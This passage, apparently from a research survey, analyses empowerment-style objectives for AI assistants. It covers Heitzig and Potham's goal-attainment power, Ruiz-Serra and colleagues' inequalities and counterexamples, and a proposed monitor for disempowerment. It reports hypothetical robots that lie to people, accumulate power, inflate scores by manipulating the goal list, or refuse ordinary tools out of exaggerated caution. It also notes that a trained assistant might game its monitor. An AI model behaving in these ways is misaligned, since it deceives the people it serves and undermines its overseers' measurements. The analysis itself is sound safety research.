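Heitzig and Potham report other behaviour that people might not welcome. In one toy case from the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or refuse. If they predict each other correctly, one refuses and always succeeds, while the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will refuse, both cooperate, and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises their combined score from −3.3 bits to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham are not sure this is undesirable, but suggest a penalty for giving people false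 beliefs about each other. In another toy case, the robot keeps all the switches that only it can read and ends up with more power than the person it is helping.

### What it needs instead of a person's values

The robot never forms a belief about what anyone currently wants, so it cannot settle on the wrong goal and has no reason to persuade people to want something easier. But it also ignores good evidence about what they want. If it had watched the traveller from the earlier example wrap a present for a friend in village A, it would still open the road to B, C and D, because three attainable goals are worth 1.58 bits and one is worth 0 bits.

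As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the robot learns. A robot that was 90% sure the person's goal was village A would then open the road to A. Depending on how quickly it updated the weights, it could behave like anything from a pure empowerer to an ordinary assistant. They also suggest using power as a limit. The robot would infer its user's goal and help with it, as long as it did not expect everyone's long-term power to fall. Both versions need value learning, but a mistake about someone's goal would do less damage than in a system that relied on value learning alone.

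Even the original version of Heitzig and Potham's method shares a requirement with value learning. It doesn't need Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function, but it does need their planner, which turns goals into behaviour, because the robot has to predict what someone would do if they had each goal on the list. The robot could learn this from people whose goals it knows, as in the Minecraft experiment, but only where someone can supply the goals.

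Errors in this model can affect every decision the robot makes. If a person's β were 5 instead of 3, the best number of options would be about 147 rather than 19. Overestimating people is a particular risk, because a robot that overestimates how well they can use the options it gives them will also overestimate how well it is doing. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce this kind of "wishful thinking". In the 2025 version, they deliberately made the model unrealistic. It assumes that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it has not ruled out, which gives the robot a stronger reason to make commitments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (including Heitzig), who relate this measure to empowerment, note that their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model of those people is accurate.

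### Who writes the list of goals

The list of goals strongly affects what the robot does. If "be at the window", "be at the door" and "be at the desk" each appear once, clearing the way to the window and the door is worth more than clearing the way to the desk. If the list instead has 16 versions of being at the desk, one for each pen the person might pick up, the robot clears the way to the desk. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the result then depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states, which is a problem for empowerment too.

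The list treats harmful goals like any others. Being able to poison a neighbour adds as much to someone's power as being able to cook the neighbour dinner, if both are equally easy. The formula also counts the neighbour's loss of power if the robot expects the person to carry out the poisoning. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the robot to be reluctant to give people dangerous means, especially when the danger is to someone else. But the robot has to predict how often people will pursue each goal, and the 2025 version assumes that all goals are equally likely. If one goal in 1,000 is murder, the robot will greatly overestimate how many people are murderers and might refuse to give anyone a kitchen knife. A more realistic estimate requires knowing what people want.

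In an example from the 2025 paper, the robot can give someone a pill that puts them into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, because it gives them another option. But if they could otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot will hand over the pill only if it estimates that the chance of their taking it at any step is less than about one in a million. Like Cannell's AI, the robot would be just as reluctant if the person had thought about the decision for years.

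A robot that can influence the list of goals can raise its score more easily by changing the list than by helping anyone. If someone can attain only one goal, being in the room, they have 0 bits of power. Splitting that goal into eight equally certain versions, such as being in the room while a particular lamp is on, gives them 3 bits, although their situation hasn't changed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot maximising this measure can manipulate the choice of goals to raise its score, and leave the fix to a companion paper. The danger is greatest if the robot's own learning produces the list, and Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people.

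## When maximum empowerment leaves every goal out of reach

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how much empowerment and goal-attainment power can differ. In one of their examples, the assistant that gives a person the most empowerment leaves them unable to attain any of their possible goals. The proof uses a third measure that links the other two.

### What an observer learns about the goal

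*Goal revelation* is how much someone learns, on average, about a person's goal by watching what happens:

R = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the person's goal, and ξ is the path of states over a fixed number of steps. The observer starts with a list of N possible goals and considers them equally likely, so the revelation R is at most log₂ N bits. Suppose a person wants to be in one of four rooms. If people always walk into the room they want, R is 2 bits, the maximum. If the rooms lie along two passages, two on each, and time always runs out while the person is still in a passage, the observer can only narrow the four goals down to two, and R is 1 bit.

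Revelation can fall short of the maximum because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours have the same results. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching reveals at most 1 bit about the goal. The measure also does not depend on whether people get what they want. Someone who wants the kitchen but always ends up in the garage still fully reveals their goal, as long as people who want other rooms end up somewhere else.

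### From attainable goals up to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that four quantities always come in the same order:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(Aₕ → ξ) ≤ E

B is a minimum calculated from goal-attainment power. Aₕ denotes the person's actions and the arrow directed information. E is the closed-loop version of empowerment, which counts whole paths.

The first inequality holds because people who usually attain their goals give them away. An observer can simply guess that the person wanted whatever they attained. This needs a rule for paths that reach several goals, so the researchers count only the first goal reached. *Fano's inequality* then limits how much uncertainty can remain for an observer who guesses wrongly a fraction e of the time. Subtracting that limit from the starting uncertainty gives:

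B = log₂ N − H(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other goal it was if the guess is wrong. With four goals that people attain 90% of the time, e is at most 0.1 and B is 1.37 bits. B reaches 2 bits if success is certain and falls to zero if people succeed only 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. Goal-attainment power I sets the highest possible error rate, e = 1 − 2^I / N, so more power raises the minimum, B.

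Goal-attainment power itself can be higher than empowerment, so only B belongs at the bottom of the chain. Heitzig and Potham proved that goal-attainment power is never lower than empowerment for a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice, if every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1.

The second inequality holds because the assistant cannot see the goal. The goal can therefore affect the world only through the person's actions, and the path cannot reveal more about it than those actions pass on. The usual proof of this fails under feedback, when people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp comes on red or green at random, and the person nods if it is the colour they wanted. The lamp alone reveals nothing about what they wanted, but the lamp and the nod together reveal it completely, even though the nod did not affect the lamp. Directed information leaves out this kind of link. Any remaining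 gap between the two quantities comes from variation in the person's actions that their goal does not explain, such as hesitation or experimenting, so there is no gap for someone who always acts the same way for a given goal.

The third inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of behaving, including the way the person actually behaves.

None of this works in reverse. An assistant can raise empowerment while revelation stays at zero, or keep revelation high while nobody attains anything.

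### Four rooms and seven switches

In the first counterexample, a person is in a hall with four rooms leading off it. Each possible goal is to be in a particular room. There is also a board of seven switches, unrelated to these goals. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait, and once they enter a room, they stay there. The assistant can make either the rooms or the switches work, but not both.

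Nothing here is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different paths. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing at each step (trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting). With these eight options, three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits. If the rooms work instead, the person can enter any of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

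| What the assistant enables | Empowerment, whole paths | Empowerment, endpoints only | Information from actual behaviour | Revelation | Goals attainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches | 9.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rooms | 3.70 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 | All four |

An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore enables the switches. The person keeps trying the door they want, nothing happens, and an observer learns nothing. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would reveal at most 2 bits, and the assistant would still score 9 for ignoring the signal.

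The result also holds under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states. Three steps can produce 64 settings of the board but only five locations for the person. Counting whole paths makes the gap larger.

With m switches, N goals and T steps, the path-based score is T · log₂(m + 1) for the switches and log₂(NT + 1) for the rooms. The switches' score grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the rooms' score grows only logarithmically. Over ten steps, the switches score 30 bits and the rooms 5.4. Over 100 steps, they score 300 and 8.6. Adding switches also widens the gap without limit, since it raises only the switches' score. A longer horizon could help when a tunnel or a door misled a short-sighted assistant, but here it increases the wrong choice's advantage.

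The example works only if the assistant can't enable both the rooms and the switches. If it could, it would, because that gives more than 9 bits. But such trade-offs are common because time, money and attention are limited. An assistant with one hour to spend on a broken laptop might have to choose between restoring a menu of 50 colour themes and getting the email working, and a count of distinguishable outcomes could easily favour the themes.

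To avoid this mistake, goal-attainment power also needs a list of goals that includes the rooms but not the switches, and someone has to make that choice beforehand. If every state of the world counts as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggested, and delay doesn't matter, goal-attainment power also gives the switches a higher score, 6 bits to 2.32.

### Swapping the controls

In the second counterexample, a person has two possible goals and a button for each. The button for the person's goal achieves it 90% of the time. Otherwise the attempt fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer therefore learns the goal, which is worth 1 bit, 90% of the time and learns nothing the other 10%, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

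Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that each button brings about the other goal. The person presses the same button as before and never gets what they want. An observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal from the result as often as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the minimum B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

Empowerment is 0.9 bits before and after the swap too, and Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment had the same weakness.

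The drop to zero assumes the person never adapts. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. That might take a few seconds with two buttons, but they might never work it out with a hundred unlabelled buttons or a choice they make only once.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already described a version of this problem in *First Contact*. If you randomly rearrange the letters on a keyboard, every key still produces exactly one character, so the keys carry as much information about the next character as before, but the keyboard is much harder to use. The researchers wanted a program that could learn to translate someone's signals, such as hand gestures, into actions without knowing what the person was trying to do, so they needed a score that could distinguish a good layout from a scrambled one.

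Their remedy was to add a second quantity, the information that the situation carries about the person's command. They assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, because they guess, panic or try things out. With a good interface, someone in the same situation tends to give the same command. Rewarding consistency alone would not work, since an interface could frustrate people so much that they always gave the same useless command, so the added term also rewards different commands in different situations.

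Twelve people tested this with a mouse whose movements the program rotated by an unknown angle. They moved a cursor to targets for ten rounds with each rotation, and the program used its score to choose which angle to try next. In under 30 minutes, it usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. People reached the targets much faster with these settings than with random rotations.

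The second answer is a complete swap, in which every mouse movement sends the cursor the opposite way. The remedy did not rule it out, but people could cope with it. One participant imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and found 90 degrees the hardest. So layouts that people can learn seem to score higher, whether or not they are natural. This is good evidence that people can adapt to some swaps, at least when they get immediate feedback and many attempts.

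Reddy and colleagues also checked their score against data from earlier studies, including one of a Lunar Lander co-pilot. When the score measured players' influence over the next moment, players with lower scores did better. The co-pilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands, which reduced their immediate influence but increased their influence over the rest of the game. When the researchers measured influence over the end of the game instead, higher scores went with better results. Choosing between the two measures requires knowing whether users care about the next moment or the final outcome, which is a small piece of value learning.

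Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure attainment directly. This needs no assumption about noisy commands, but it does need a model of how people respond to the controls. If people in the model learn any layout perfectly, a scrambled keyboard scores as well as a normal one, and if they never learn, an inverted mouse looks useless.

### Fifty thousand random states

The researchers built both counterexamples to make the measures diverge. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, they also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person could take one of eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, which were also the five possible goals. The person knew the probabilities and always took the action most likely to produce their goal.

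The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation was 0.497 bits, and the average minimum B was 0.274 bits. The person's behaviour therefore revealed about 85% of what their empowerment allowed, and B guaranteed a little over half of the amount revealed. Average goal-attainment power was 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment.

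Revelation was far below its maximum of 2.32 bits. Unreliable actions accounted for 1.687 bits of the shortfall, and the other 0.138 bits came from the one-third of states in which the same action was best for more than one goal.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Environments where both pick the same best state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
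| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | – |

A rank correlation of 0.75 means that the measures agree on which of two random states is better 88% of the time. At 0.58, they agree 79% of the time. They also agree on the best state far more often than chance would predict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated measures would have the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

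An assistant that maximised empowerment in these environments would therefore usually do fairly well. But the setting favours agreement between empowerment and revelation, as the researchers acknowledge. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches for the assistant to prefer. The person also knows exactly what each action does, so there are no swapped controls to confuse them. Adding either problem could remove the agreement entirely. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Homes and workplaces are much larger and contain many things that are irrelevant to anyone's goals.

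### Which assistants would choose the switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the switchboard result applies to earlier assistance methods that ignore goals, wherever people can control more things than they have possible goals. They name AvE, ESR, Salge and Polani's three quantities, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' choice measures. The warning is fair, but the switchboard example itself would not work against several of these methods because of how they are defined.

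One such detail is what counts as an outcome. If Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruist counted only the squares a leader can reach, the switches would add nothing and it would open the rooms. Du and colleagues similarly based their lander bonus on the craft's position alone, and kept it small relative to the reward for landing. Both protections depend on the designer knowing roughly what matters. The foraging altruist had to count apples as well as positions, and the formula gives no reason to count apples but not switches.

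*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* protects against this differently, by using effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do. If someone keeps trying the doors and never touches the switches, enabling the switches gives the assistant no reward, while enabling the rooms gives it 2 bits. The ESR assistant should therefore open the rooms, but only while the person keeps trying the doors. If they gave up and began flipping switches at random, each flip could carry up to 3 bits, and an assistant that learned from this behaviour might never open the rooms. The paper's theorem linking effective empowerment to reward would not rule this out, because it assumes that every state, including every setting of the switches, is equally likely to matter.

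The result about swapped controls applies to any measure that does not check which outcome goes with which goal, including effective empowerment and all the versions of choice. Only the person's ability to learn the new controls, or a score for attainment, can keep the swap from putting every goal out of reach.

### A monitor for deployed systems

B is hard to calculate for a system already in use, because it depends on what people would do if they had goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound on revelation, which needs only records of what happened and also works when one path can satisfy several goals:

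R ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The success rate p is the share of sessions in which people reach the goal they were pursuing. The chance rate q is the average number of listed goals that a session satisfies, wanted or not, divided by N. The bound measures how far p is from q.

Suppose a company's assistant handles four kinds of request, and every session satisfies exactly one of them, so q is 25%.

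| Sessions in which people get what they wanted | Lower bound on revelation (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

A fall from 1.37 to 0.40 bits could show the company that its users are losing control, so the researchers suggest the bound as one way to track gradual disempowerment. But a system that never gives people what they want scores slightly higher than one that succeeds 60% of the time, because consistent failure also gives information about the goal. The company would therefore have to check whether p is above or below q. Once it has those two numbers, converting them to bits may not add much beyond making the results comparable with the other measures.

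Collecting the numbers is harder. Someone has to record what each user was trying to do and decide which goals each session satisfied. The monitor therefore requires some of the information about people's goals that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary, although only to check the assistant, not to run it. The monitor would also miss goals that are not on the list, including any that people have stopped pursuing because the system made them impossible.

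Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the bound for monitoring, not for training, because rewarding a system for its score on a measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained to raise the bound might steer people towards the requests it handles most reliably. They also do not claim that empowerment, revelation or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself.
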